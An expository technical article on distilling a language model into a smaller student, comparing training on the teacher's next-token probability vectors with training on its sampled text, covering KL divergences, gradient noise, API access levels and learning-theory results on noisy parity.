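# Distilling a language model from its next-token probabilities or from its sampled text

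## Teachers, students and two kinds of access

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), Fang, Lu and colleagues credit the classical form of the method to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. Engineers use distillation mainly to get a small, cheap model that behaves like a large, expensive one.

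Someone who has the weights of a teacher language model can compute the probability it gives to every possible next word, and train the student to reproduce those probabilities. Someone who can use the teacher only through a commercial interface may get only the text it generates, and can train the student on that. Both methods are called distillation. How much someone without the weights loses depends partly on mathematics and partly on exactly what the interface returns, and both need some definitions first.

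### From a prefix to a text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. The prefix is the prompt plus any text the model has generated so far. The network uses the prefix to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives every token a probability. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, and the logarithm of a token's probability is its logprob.

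Fang and colleagues describe an image classifier whose output for one picture is 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. Suppose a language model assigns the same probabilities to those four words, and practically nothing to any other, after the prefix "Under the hedge sat a". Logits of 3.58, 2.30, 1.10 and 0 would produce these probabilities, since their exponentials are roughly 36, 10, 3 and 1, which sum to 50. Dividing every logit by a number called the temperature before the softmax changes how sharp the distribution is. A temperature of 2 flattens this one to 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08.

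To generate text, a program picks one token, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, lists the usual ways of picking a token. Random sampling draws from the unmodified distribution, so "cat" comes up 72% of the time. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it never produces "fox" at this prefix. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one and draws from those; with k = 2, the example becomes 0.78 for "cat" and 0.22 for "fox". Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. These settings matter when training on generated text, because only plain random sampling at temperature 1 yields text that follows the model's own distribution.

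The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities. If the model gives "fox" a probability of 0.20, and "cub" a probability of 0.10 after "fox", the continuation "fox cub" has probability 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. The logprobs add. As Tewari points out, this factorisation is an exact identity of probability theory. For anyone copying a model, it matters a great deal that each probability is conditional on the preceding tokens in that same text. The probability of "cub" after "cat", for example, can't be used to score "fox cub".

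### Cross-entropy and forward KL

Let the student give the four words 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. The cross-entropy between teacher and student is the student's negative logprob, averaged with the teacher's probabilities as weights:

0.72 × 0.693 + 0.20 × 1.386 + 0.06 × 1.897 + 0.02 × 2.303 ≈ 0.94

A perfect copy would not bring this to zero. It would bring it to 0.81, which is the teacher's entropy, the uncertainty in the teacher's own distribution. The remaining 0.13 is the forward KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student. Writing q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's, with the sum running over the vocabulary:

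KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) · log( q(v) / p(v) )

Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain why researchers use cross-entropy and forward KL interchangeably. Cross-entropy equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL, and the teacher does not change during training, so whatever lowers one lowers the other by the same amount.

Swapping the arguments gives a different measure, the reverse KL, which averages over the student's distribution and comes to 0.17 in the example. Forward KL most heavily penalises giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, whereas reverse KL most heavily penalises giving too much to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. A student with enough capacity to match the teacher exactly would minimise both. A smaller student can only approximate the teacher, and the best approximation depends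 on which measure is used.

Both divergences measure fidelity, meaning how closely the student's distribution or behaviour matches the teacher's. Fidelity is separate from how well the student performs tasks or predicts ordinary text. Song and Zheng make this point about the distillation scaling laws that Busbridge and colleagues fitted in 2025, which predict the student's cross-entropy on held-out text but not its divergence from the teacher.

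### Word-level and sequence-level distillation

The two standard names come from machine translation. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), Kim and Rush wanted to shrink translation models, which produce a target sentence one word at a time from a source sentence. Ordinary training shows the model a human translation and, at each position, penalises it by the negative log probability it assigned to the translator's word. In effect, the training target at each position is a vector with a 1 for that word and a 0 for every other word.

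Word-level distillation replaces this vector with the teacher's next-token distribution. The loss at each position is the cross-entropy just defined, summed over the vocabulary, and the training loss sums this over all positions in the sentence. The prefixes still come from the human translation. Kim and Rush weighted the distillation loss equally with the ordinary loss on the human word.

Sequence-level distillation applies the same idea to complete sentences. Its ideal loss sums the student's negative logprob over every possible target sentence, weighted by the teacher's probability for that sentence. Computing this sum is intractable because the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length. Kim and Rush therefore replaced the teacher's distribution with its single most probable sentence. Finding that sentence exactly is intractable too, so they used beam search, which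 extends a handful of partial outputs by one word at each step and keeps only the best-scoring ones. They trained a teacher, ran beam search with it over the source side of the training set, and trained the student on the output as if people had written it. Students trained with either version of distillation did better than a student trained without a teacher.

Kim and Rush admit that a single sentence is a poor approximation of the teacher's distribution. They had expected one output to hold much of the teacher's probability, but they found that the output of a search with one candidate held on average 1.3% for German to English and 2.3% for Thai to English. A list of five candidates held 2.8% and 3.8%. In a footnote, they mention sampling sentences from the teacher instead, but they set this aside because the approximate best sentence worked well in practice.

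Training on sampled text and training on beam-search text lead to different ideal students. The loss on sampled text, averaged over many draws, equals the ideal sequence-level loss, and a student minimises it by matching the teacher's distribution. With beam-search text, the student minimises the loss by putting all its probability on the search result. That may be exactly what a translation service wants, but it doesn't copy the teacher's distribution, however well the student translates. From here on, sequence-level distillation means ordinary next-token training on text the teacher generated, whatever method the teacher used to generate it.

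### Two choices behind the names

By the chain rule, the logprob of a sentence is a sum over its positions, so the ideal sequence-level loss is the word-level cross-entropy at each position, averaged over prefixes that the teacher generates. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding identity for the reverse KL, where the prefixes come from the student. Kim and Rush call the word-level and sequence-level losses inherently different because the sequence-level loss sums over exponentially many terms, but the ideal losses differ only in where the prefixes come from. The losses used in practice also differ in whether the teacher provides a vector of probabilities or a single word at each position, and the names "word-level" and "sequence-level" don't distinguish between these two differences.

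Prefixes can come from existing text, the teacher's output or the student's output. Training usually uses a fixed text, an arrangement known as teacher forcing (Tewari). The "teacher" in that term is the reference text, not the teacher model in distillation. A known drawback is that the deployed student must continue from its own output, including its mistakes, and may never have trained on such prefixes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate text and the teacher score it.

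At each prefix, the teacher can provide the full vector of next-token probabilities, the top-k entries of that vector, one emitted token with its logprob, or one emitted token without its logprob. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens of a next-token distribution, and the tail mass is the total probability of the tokens it drops. In the example, the tail mass is 0.08 when k = 2.

Almost any pairing of prefix source and teacher signal is possible, and most have been used. Word-level distillation in Kim and Rush's form pairs corpus prefixes with the teacher's full probability vectors. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) describes a version for large models that needs less storage. Teacher and student process the same training sequence, and the trainers store only the teacher's k largest logits at each position because full vectors take too much room. Sequence-level distillation pairs the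 teacher's prefixes with tokens alone. Kim and Rush also combined the two methods, training the student on teacher-generated sentences while matching the teacher's full vectors along them, so neither "word-level" nor "sequence-level" alone describes that run well.

Li and colleagues define three grades of supervision on the student's own text. The full-vocabulary grade computes the reverse KL over every token at every prefix. The top-k grade restricts it to k tokens and rescales both distributions over that subset. The sampled-token grade uses only the difference between the student's and the teacher's logprob for the token that the student wrote. This difference is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL and requires only one number per position from the teacher. *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) uses the same three-way division. The teacher can also provide supervision through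 text alone, without probabilities. Song and Zheng mention a method named DASD in which the teacher continues text that the student began, and the student then trains on the continuation.

"Top-k" distillation can select tokens by the teacher's ranking or the student's, and the two require different access to the teacher. *Let the Data Decide* keeps the tokens that rank highest under the teacher. Li and colleagues, like *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?*, keep those that rank highest under the student, then look up the teacher's probability for each. A developer with the teacher's weights can use either method, but a customer whose interface returns just the teacher's highest-ranked tokens can use only the first, unless the two lists coincide.

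All the vector-based pairings also require the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, so that corresponding entries in their vectors refer to the same token. Training on text doesn't require this, because the student can split the text into its own tokens.

### Evaluators and generators

*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) introduced learning theory's terms for the difference between scoring and sampling. Let D be a probability distribution over strings of n bits. An evaluator for D is a circuit that takes a string y as input and outputs its probability, D[y]. A generator for D is a circuit that takes truly random bits as input and outputs a string distributed according to D. The size of each circuit must be at most polynomial in n.

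Kearns and colleagues measure the error of an approximate copy by forward KL, the average number of extra bits needed to compress the outputs of D with a code designed for the copy. An evaluator or generator is ε-good if its forward KL from D is at most ε. A class of distributions is efficiently learnable with an evaluator (or with a generator) if some algorithm, given samples from any unknown D in the class, outputs an ε-good evaluator (or generator) with probability at least 1 − δ, in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

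In these definitions, "evaluator" and "generator" describe what the learner must produce. In both cases the learner receives independent samples from D. Here the words will describe what the learner receives. Evaluator access lets the learner submit a string and get the probability the teacher gives it. Generator access lets the learner draw samples from the teacher, without their probabilities. *Free Fermion Distributions Are Hard to Learn* (2023) later defines learning from a given oracle "with respect to a generator (evaluator)", so the learner's source of information and the form of its answer can vary independently.

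In general, being able to sample from a distribution efficiently does not imply being able to compute its probabilities efficiently, or vice versa. Kearns and colleagues consider circuits in which each output bit is the OR of at most k random input bits. Sampling from such a circuit is easy, but from k = 3 upward, computing the probability of a given output is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula, which nobody expects to be possible efficiently. For small fixed k, they still give an efficient algorithm that reconstructs the generating circuit exactly from samples. Naor gives an example of the reverse in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*. As Tewari explains it, anyone can compute the probability of an outcome in Naor's construction from public information, but producing a new valid sample requires inverting a cryptographic function without the key. *On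 the Quantum versus Classical Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (2020) therefore calls learning to evaluate and learning to generate incomparable problems.

This hardness doesn't apply to ordinary language models. Tewari lists models that predict one token after another among those that support both sampling and scoring. Such a model generates text by sampling from its next-token distributions, and by the chain rule, multiplying the probabilities that those distributions assign to a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text. Whoever runs the teacher can therefore offer evaluator access with little extra computation, so when a copier lacks it, the reason is how the interface was designed.

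### Levels of access

The table lists the possibilities roughly from most to least informative. "Prompt" here means the caller's input, and "opening" means the first part of the teacher's reply, which some interfaces let the caller write.

| Access | Caller supplies | Teacher returns | Can the caller score any string? | Training it directly supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vectors | Any prefix | A probability for every token in the vocabulary | Yes | Word-level distillation on any text |
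| String scoring (evaluator access) | A complete string | The logprob of each token in it | Yes | Sampled-token supervision on the student's text |
| Top-k at chosen prefixes | Prompt and opening | The k most probable next tokens, with logprobs | Only if every token of the string is in the top k at its prefix | Truncated word-level distillation on any text |
| Logprobs on the teacher's output | Prompt | Text, the logprob of each emitted token, sometimes a few alternatives | No | Sequence-level distillation; truncated word-level distillation on the teacher's text if there are alternatives |
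| Chosen-prefix sampling | Prompt and opening | A continuation as text | No | Sequence-level distillation, including continuations of the student's text |
| Text alone | Prompt | Text | No | Sequence-level distillation |

The order is not strict. String scoring covers tokens of any rank but returns only one number per position, so recovering the full vector at a single prefix would take one submission for every entry in the vocabulary. Top-k access returns several numbers at once, but only for the k most likely tokens. Chosen-prefix sampling gives no probabilities, but it can cover prefixes that logprobs on the teacher's own output cannot. An interface may also combine rows.

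The fourth row, an interface that attaches logprobs to everything it generates, is the easiest to mistake for evaluator access. It gives next-token probabilities only for prefixes that the teacher visited while generating its reply. Suppose a caller wants the probability of "fox cub" in the running example, and the teacher replies "cat asleep". The reply includes the logprobs of "cat" and of "asleep" after "cat". With alternatives switched on, the caller also learns that "fox" had probability 0.20 at the first position. But the alternatives at the second position are words that might have followed "cat", so the caller still doesn't learn the probability of "cub" after "fox". The older documentation in Anyscale's *Output log probabilities* describes an interface like this, which gave the logprob of each output token and up to five top alternatives at each position.

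A copier can, in principle, keep sampling from the teacher until it writes the desired string, but the expected number of attempts is one divided by the string's probability. For a string of twenty tokens, each with probability one half, that is about a million attempts. Most strings a copier might care about, such as a paragraph the student wrote, are far less probable.

To score an arbitrary string, a caller needs the network to process it as given. The most direct way is an option that some servers call "echo". NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* explains that a request for logprobs with this option returns the caller's input along with the logprobs of its tokens. Testers use this for multiple-choice benchmarks, where they score each candidate answer and take the most probable. According to the same documentation, such tests need a completions endpoint, which continues raw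 text, and will not run on a chat endpoint, which wraps the caller's words in a conversation format. The *chat templates* documentation for lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing program, describes the same restriction.

Without echo, a caller who can choose the opening of the reply can still score a string one token at a time. The caller supplies the string up to some point as the opening, requests one more token with its top-k logprobs, looks up the string's actual next token in the list, appends it and repeats. A string of T tokens takes T requests. The method fails at the first token outside the top k, because the caller learns only that the token's probability is no higher than the lowest probability on the list or the tail mass, whichever is smaller. Full probability vectors or echo would avoid this problem.

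On every route, the teacher assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, and the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. The server returns a score only for the split it processed, which is why NVIDIA asks testers to have the model's own tokenizer files available.

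## Why a probability vector carries less noise than a sampled token

On text that the teacher wrote by plain random sampling, training on the tokens alone moves the student in the same direction, on average, as training on the teacher's full next-token distributions. But the update from a single sampled token can differ a lot from that average.

### The same gradient on average

Let q(y) and p(y) be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a whole text y, including the token that ends it. Let hₜ be the prefix before the t-th token, yₜ. Both probabilities are products over positions, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

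log( q(y) / p(y) ) = Σₜ log( q(yₜ | hₜ) / p(yₜ | hₜ) )

The average of the left side over the teacher's texts is the forward KL between the two models as distributions over texts. To average a term on the right, hold the prefix fixed and average over the next token first. This gives the forward KL between the two next-token distributions at that prefix. Averaging over prefixes then gives the chain rule:

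KL over texts = average over the teacher's texts of Σₜ KL( q(· | hₜ) ‖ p(· | hₜ) )

In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) write the same identity as a sum over all possible prefixes, each weighted by the probability that a text begins with it. They credit the identity to Malagutti and colleagues. The identity requires a finite cross-entropy, which rules out a student that gives zero probability to something the teacher might write.

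In the running example, the forward KL at the first position was 0.13. Suppose that at the second position it is 0.10 after "cat", 0.30 after "fox" and 0.50 after "dog" or "rabbit", and that the text ends there. The forward KL over two-word texts is then 0.13 + 0.72 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.08 × 0.50 ≈ 0.30. The student's largest errors come after "dog" and "rabbit", but they add only 0.04 to the total because the teacher seldom writes those words.

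The teacher's texts don't depend on the student's parameters, so the gradient of the sequence-level distillation loss is an average of gradients over those texts. At a given prefix, the teacher samples token v with probability q(v), and training on v follows the gradient of −log p(v), where p(v) is the student's probability for v. The average over samples is the gradient of −Σ q(v) log p(v), which is the cross-entropy with the teacher's full vector. On text sampled at temperature 1, sequence-level distillation therefore has the same expected gradient as word-level distillation, and the same student minimizes both losses. This equality doesn't cover word-level distillation on a human corpus, which weights the prefixes differently.

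### The extra noise at one prefix

Kim and Rush gave lower gradient variance as one reason for training on the teacher's vector, citing Hinton and colleagues. The reduction at a single prefix can be calculated from the gradients. With a sampled token y, the derivative of the loss −log p(y) with respect to the student's logits is p − e(y), where p is the student's probability vector and e(y) has a 1 for y and a 0 for every other token. With the teacher's vector q, the derivative is p − q.

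In the running example, the teacher's probabilities for "cat", "fox", "dog" and "rabbit" are q = (0.72, 0.20, 0.06, 0.02), and the student's are p = (0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10). The vector gradient is (−0.22, 0.05, 0.09, 0.08). Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of "cat" and lowers the other three. If the teacher samples "cat", the gradient is (−0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10), which has the right signs but is too large. If the teacher samples "fox", the gradient is (0.50, −0.75, 0.15, 0.10), so the update wrongly lowers the logit of "cat" and raises that of "fox". The sampled gradients approach the vector gradient only when averaged over many draws.

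The error in a single draw is q − e(y). Its entry for token v is the deviation of a yes-or-no variable from its mean, with variance q(v)(1 − q(v)). Adding these up gives the expected squared length of the error:

extra noise = Σ q(v)(1 − q(v)) = 1 − Σ q(v)²

This is also the probability that two independent draws from the teacher at that prefix disagree. For q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), it is 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46. For q = (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), it is about 0.06. The vector thus removes almost eight times as much noise in the first case, where the probability is more spread out, as in the second, where nearly all of it is on one token. When the prefix nearly determines the next token, as in the middle of a familiar name, one sampled token is already close to the full vector.

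The student's probabilities don't appear in the formula, so the noise stays the same as the student improves. In the running example, the noise in one sampled token is 0.44, about seven times the squared length of the vector gradient, which is 0.065. That gradient, p − q, shrinks towards zero as the student improves. A trainer who has only tokens must therefore use larger batches or smaller steps to average out the noise. With vectors, the updates at a prefix shrink to zero as the student matches the teacher there.

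These figures measure noise in the logits. The error reaches the network's parameters through a matrix of derivatives that differs from prefix to prefix. The error still averages zero in the parameters, but it can be larger or smaller than 1 − Σq² suggests.

### Variation between prefixes

A batch of training data contains only some of the possible prefixes, and the gradient differs from one prefix to another. For a randomly chosen training position, the law of total variance says that the variance of the sampled-token gradient is the variance of the vector gradient across prefixes plus the average variance within a prefix. Exact vectors remove only the within-prefix part. For example, perfect vectors collected along a hundred legal contracts still provide no evidence about how the teacher writes poetry.

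Amini and colleagues measured the split for a related quantity, the KL divergence between a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to write positive film reviews and the model it started from. They sampled 4,000 texts for each of 512 prompts. With one sampled text per prompt, estimates that used only the logprobs of the emitted tokens had a mean of 6.76 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Using the full probability vectors to compute the exact KL at each position along the same text reduced the standard deviation to 0.11. This cut the variance by about half, roughly as much as a second sampled text would have. The proportions could differ for a training gradient.

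They also state a theorem that the exact per-position estimate never has the higher variance. For one position, this follows from the law above. For a whole text, it can fail because a sampled token also determines the later prefixes, and errors at different positions can cancel. Suppose the teacher writes "A C" or "B C" with probability 0.5 each. The student gives A probability 0.6 and then C probability 2/3, and gives B probability 0.4 and then C probability 1. The student therefore gives each text a probability of 0.4, so every sampled text yields the same log ratio, log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.22, and the variance is zero. The exact per-position KLs do vary, adding up to 0.43 along "A C" and 0.02 along "B C". Vectors are therefore certain to have an advantage at each position. They are also certain to have one over whole texts when the student nearly matches the teacher, because the vector gradient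 then approaches zero at every prefix. Otherwise, the advantage over whole texts depends on the models, though the GPT-2 measurements suggest that it usually exists.

### Rebuilding the vector from repeated draws

A copier who receives only text can sample the next token n times from the same prefix and estimate q from the observed frequencies. Some trainers have used this method. The squared error of the estimate is the noise above divided by n, so with q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a hundred draws reduce the error from 0.46 to 0.0046.

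The error also falls as 1/n when measured as a KL divergence. If r is the estimate and K is the number of tokens with non-zero probability, the average of Σ (r(v) − q(v))² / q(v) is (K − 1)/n. When r is close to q, KL(r ‖ q) is approximately half of that sum. With three tokens, the expected KL is therefore about 1/n, or 0.01 after a hundred draws. For a distribution spread over thousands of tokens, the approximation is accurate only when n is very large, but the expected KL never exceeds (K − 1)/n.

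KL(r ‖ q), from the estimate to the truth, stays finite when a token never appears in the sample, but the forward KL, from q to r, becomes infinite. This happens often. A token with probability 0.01 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of not appearing in 100 draws, and a 5% chance of not appearing in 300. Adding a small count to every token avoids the infinity but replaces the missing probabilities with guesses. Estimates are also poor for tokens that do appear. After 100 draws, the standard error on a probability of 0.01 is about 0.01. Reducing it to 0.001 takes about 9,900 draws, whereas an interface that returns the probability vector gives the exact value without sampling.

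Ordinary sequence-level distillation almost never revisits a prefix beyond the first few tokens. If every position had the distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), two replies to the same prompt would agree on their first ten tokens with probability 0.54¹⁰, or 0.2%. With (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), they would agree 55% of the time. The student has to pool evidence from similar prefixes, and how well it does so depends on the network. The formulas for a single prefix therefore overstate how much text the student needs. However, repeated passes over stored text reuse the same sampled tokens, so averaging away their noise requires fresh text.

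Fang and colleagues give another, Bayesian way to count how many labels a probability vector is equivalent to. They combine the ordinary loss on an observed label with a distillation term of weight λ, and interpret the teacher's vector as a prior on the student's predictions. In effect, the vector adds λ extra labels for that input, split among the classes in proportion to the teacher's probabilities. If the goal is only to match the teacher, an exact vector is equivalent to an unlimited number of tokens sampled from the teacher at that prefix.

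### Low temperature and beam search change the target

The expected gradients are equal only when the text is sampled at temperature 1. Sampling at temperature 0.5 in effect squares each of the teacher's probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one. The distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes 0.49/0.54, 0.04/0.54 and 0.01/0.54, or about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. A student trained on such text converges to these numbers, and its forward KL from the teacher's original distribution settles at 0.19 however much text it trains on.

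The noise per token falls from 0.46 to 0.17. Low-temperature text is easier to fit, and someone copying the model who watches only the training loss could mistake this for progress. The distortion also compounds from token to token. If twenty positions in a row had the distribution above, the probability of choosing the top token every time would be 0.08% at temperature 1 and 14% at temperature 0.5. At the lower temperature, the student therefore sees few prefixes that contain an unusual choice.

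Greedy decoding and beam search return one output per prompt, which removes the sampling noise but leaves the student only that output to match. Kim and Rush also tried training on whichever of 35 beam-search candidates was most similar to the human translation, reasoning that a human translation is itself a noisy version of an ideal one. This can be a sensible way to train a translator, but it moves the target further from the teacher's distribution by mixing in the human reference.

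A copier who knows the sampling temperature can in principle correct for it by dividing the student's logits by the same temperature during training and removing the division afterwards. If the student's sharpened distribution matches the sharpened text, its ordinary distribution matches the teacher's. This takes more text, because the third token in the example now appears in 2% of draws instead of 10%. No such correction can recover tokens that top-k sampling, nucleus sampling or beam search never emits.

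Temperature also changes a vector target. In word-level distillation, Kim and Rush tried temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2 on the distributions, and 1 worked best.

### What happens when the teacher is wrong

Researchers developed the statistical theory of soft labels (probability vectors used as training targets) mainly to explain why distillation helps a student make better predictions about the world. In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (2021), Menon, Rawat and colleagues consider a classification problem where each input has true class probabilities and its training label is one draw from them. They compare two estimates of a student's expected loss from N examples. One uses the observed labels, and the other weights the loss on every possible label by its true probability. Both are correct on average, but the weighted estimate never has the higher variance. The variances are equal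 only if, for each input, every possible label carries the same loss. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) notes that this follows directly from the law of total variance.

Menon and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data where they knew the true probabilities. Linear students trained on those probabilities were clearly more accurate than students trained on labels when examples were few, and the gap narrowed as the training set grew. A real teacher only estimates the true probabilities, and for that case they derive a bound of this form:

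expected squared error of the estimated loss ≤ variance / N + constant × (average distance of the teacher's probabilities from the true ones)²

More examples shrink the variance term but not the distance term. How much the distance term matters depends on which distribution the trainer treats as true. If the goal is to copy the teacher faithfully, that is the teacher's own distribution, q. Text sampled at temperature 1 follows q exactly, so in this theory the teacher's vector is the ideal target and the distance is zero. The distance is positive if temperature or truncation has altered the vector, or if the goal is to predict human text or do a task well.

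The most accurate teacher does not always produce the most accurate student. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing depth on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, and distilled each into a student of depth 8. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond depth 14 their probabilities got worse, and the depth-14 teacher produced the most accurate student. In a synthetic test, the researchers distorted the true probabilities without changing the teacher's accuracy, and every distortion made the student less accurate. Raising the temperature can correct an overconfident teacher. With another pair of CIFAR-100 networks, a temperature of 2 gave the best teacher probabilities, while a temperature of 3 gave the best student. This difference is consistent with the theory, which provides only an upper bound that Menon and colleagues acknowledge may be loose.

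*Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (Dao, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) bounds the student's error using the same quantity, the mean squared distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones. According to Menon and colleagues, the paper also gives a way for teacher and student to share one training set, which the simpler bound excludes.

*A Little Help Goes a Long Way* (Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds with the same trade-off for language models. The training loss gives weight ω to the teacher's probability vectors and 1 − ω to the actual next tokens in a human corpus. The student's expected loss on new text is at most the sum of its training loss, a variance term that falls as the number of texts grows, and a term proportional to ω times the average distance between the teacher's next-token distributions and the true ones. Raising ω lowers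 the variance term but increases the term for the teacher's error.

The bound also affects whether to count data in tokens or in texts. With N texts of T tokens each, the gap between training loss and expected loss shrinks with the total number of tokens, N × T, only if no single token much changes the expected loss on the rest of the text. In the worst case, the gap shrinks with N alone, because each text counts as one independent observation. Training on probability vectors instead of sampled tokens doesn't change this. The proofs assume a bounded loss, and the token-count version also assumes a finite set of possible students, so the bounds explain the direction of an effect better than its size.

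A teacher with inaccurate probabilities can still be a better target than human text when few human tokens have been observed at a prefix. Suppose the true next-token probabilities at a prefix are (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) and the teacher's are (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). The teacher's squared error is 0.015. Observed frequencies from n human tokens have an expected squared error of 0.555/n, which drops below 0.015 once n exceeds 37. Beyond that point, a student that matches the teacher will be less accurate, on average, than one that matches the observed frequencies.

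Rawat and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and ω set to two-thirds. Early in training, the student predicted the next token more accurately than one trained without a teacher. By the end, the student that used the teacher throughout had a held-out log perplexity (average negative logprob per token) of 2.071, worse than the 1.868 reached without a teacher. Using the teacher for only the first 36,000 of 208,000 steps gave 1.863.

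The teacher's weakness alone doesn't explain the size of the failure. The teacher scored 1.951, so a perfect copy of it would have beaten 2.071. Rawat and colleagues had also flattened the teacher's distribution by raising its probabilities to the power 0.25 and rescaling them, which would turn (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into about (0.43, 0.31, 0.26). This flattening probably caused part of the damage. Next-token accuracy is less sensitive to flattening because the order of the tokens stays the same. On that measure, the student that used the teacher throughout scored 58.5%, compared with 57.7% for the teacher and 59.0% for the student trained without one.

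### What happens when the student is too small

*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* points out that the variance argument is incomplete, because a better estimate of the loss doesn't by itself explain why the student becomes more accurate. Some later work looks for the explanation in the training process. Safaryan, Peste and Alistarh (2023) show in *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* that distillation reduces the noise in stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of updating a model on small random batches. The size of the reduction depends on the quality of the teacher.

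In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) also allow the student to be smaller than the teacher. They analyse generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, with a teacher that uses all features of the input and a student that uses only some. They prove that training on observed labels and training on the teacher's predictions lead to the same final student, but training on the predictions has less random error. The reduction is at least as large as the variance of the label given the input, weighted by the student's features. The remaining noise comes from the student's inability to match the teacher.

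Applied to one next-token distribution, with p now standing for the best student of the given size, the theorem's quantities correspond to a simple sum:

average squared gradient with sampled tokens = ‖p − q‖² + (1 − Σq²)

Vectors remove the second part. A student that can match the teacher exactly has p = q, so vectors remove all the noise that persists at the end of training. A student that is too small keeps ‖p − q‖² whether it trains on vectors or tokens. Vectors therefore help least when a small student copies a confident teacher, because the part they remove is already small. If the student's best approximation of q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), vectors cut the total from 0.52 to 0.06, almost ninefold. If it misses q = (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) by a similar distance, with p = (0.77, 0.13, 0.10), the total falls only from 0.12 to 0.06.

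Lower noise also permits larger steps. Xie and colleagues compared initial step sizes in a synthetic logistic regression. Students trained on labels did best with 0.03 or 0.1, depending on the student's size. Distilled students did best with 1.0, the largest value they tried.

They tested on language models whether distillation reduces training steps more when the text is more uncertain. They sorted samples of web text into 13 subsets by the average entropy of a GPT-2 medium model's next-token distributions. On each subset they trained a new GPT-2 medium teacher and two GPT-2 small students, one on the actual next tokens and one on the teacher's full probability vectors, and counted the steps each student needed to reach the same validation loss. The distilled student needed fewer steps on every subset, and the difference was largest where entropy was high, as the noise formula predicts.

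The test is only indirect evidence for a copier, because the comparison student trained on human text, whereas a copier without probabilities trains on text sampled from the teacher. The teacher had also trained on 6.1 billion tokens of each subset and the students on only 2.48 billion, so some of the saved steps may come from information the teacher's probability vectors carried from text the students never saw. However, the test may also understate how many steps vectors can save, because Xie and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the student trained on tokens and reused it for the distilled one.

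## What can be learned from scores, from samples, and from samples at chosen prefixes

A copier who lacks probability vectors can often make up for this with more text. For some teachers, though, more text doesn't help, because learning the copy from it would take an infeasible amount of computation. Learning theorists study this problem by asking what any efficient algorithm could learn from a given kind of access. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with quantities such as the length of the text and the size of the vocabulary.

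### A secret subset of bits

Suppose a teacher generates texts of 101 tokens, each 0 or 1. The first 100 are fair coin flips. The teacher then computes the parity of the bits at a secret subset of those 100 positions. The parity is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. The last token is that parity with probability 0.75 and the opposite bit with probability 0.25. To copy this teacher, a learner has to find the subset. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem, known as learning parity with noise, as a central example of a distribution that is hard to learn from plain samples.

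The samples contain enough information to identify the right subset. It predicts the last bit in 75% of texts, and every wrong subset predicts it in 50%. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to differ from its mean. It implies that with about 2,400 texts, the right subset will outscore all the others with 99% probability. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets to score, about 10³⁰, and nothing in the texts helps narrow the search. If the secret subset has 40 positions, a guess that misses only one does no better than chance, because the missing bit flips the parity half the time. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm solves this problem, though nobody has proved it.

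If the learner can choose the prefix, it can put a 1 at one position and a 0 at the other 99. The parity is then 1 if that position is in the secret subset and 0 if it isn't, so the last bit is 1 with probability 0.75 or 0.25 respectively. A learner that can see this probability needs one query per position, or 100 in total.

A learner who sees only a sampled bit can repeat the query and take the majority. After m draws, the probability of a wrong majority is at most exp(−2m × 0.25²) = exp(−m/8). To keep the total risk over 100 positions below 1%, the learner needs 100 × exp(−m/8) ≤ 0.01, which gives 74 draws per position and 7,400 in total. This is about three times the 2,400 plain samples that would be enough in principle, but the learner only has to count votes. The teacher would almost never write these prefixes itself, since the probability that 100 coin flips contain exactly one 1 is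 100/2¹⁰⁰.

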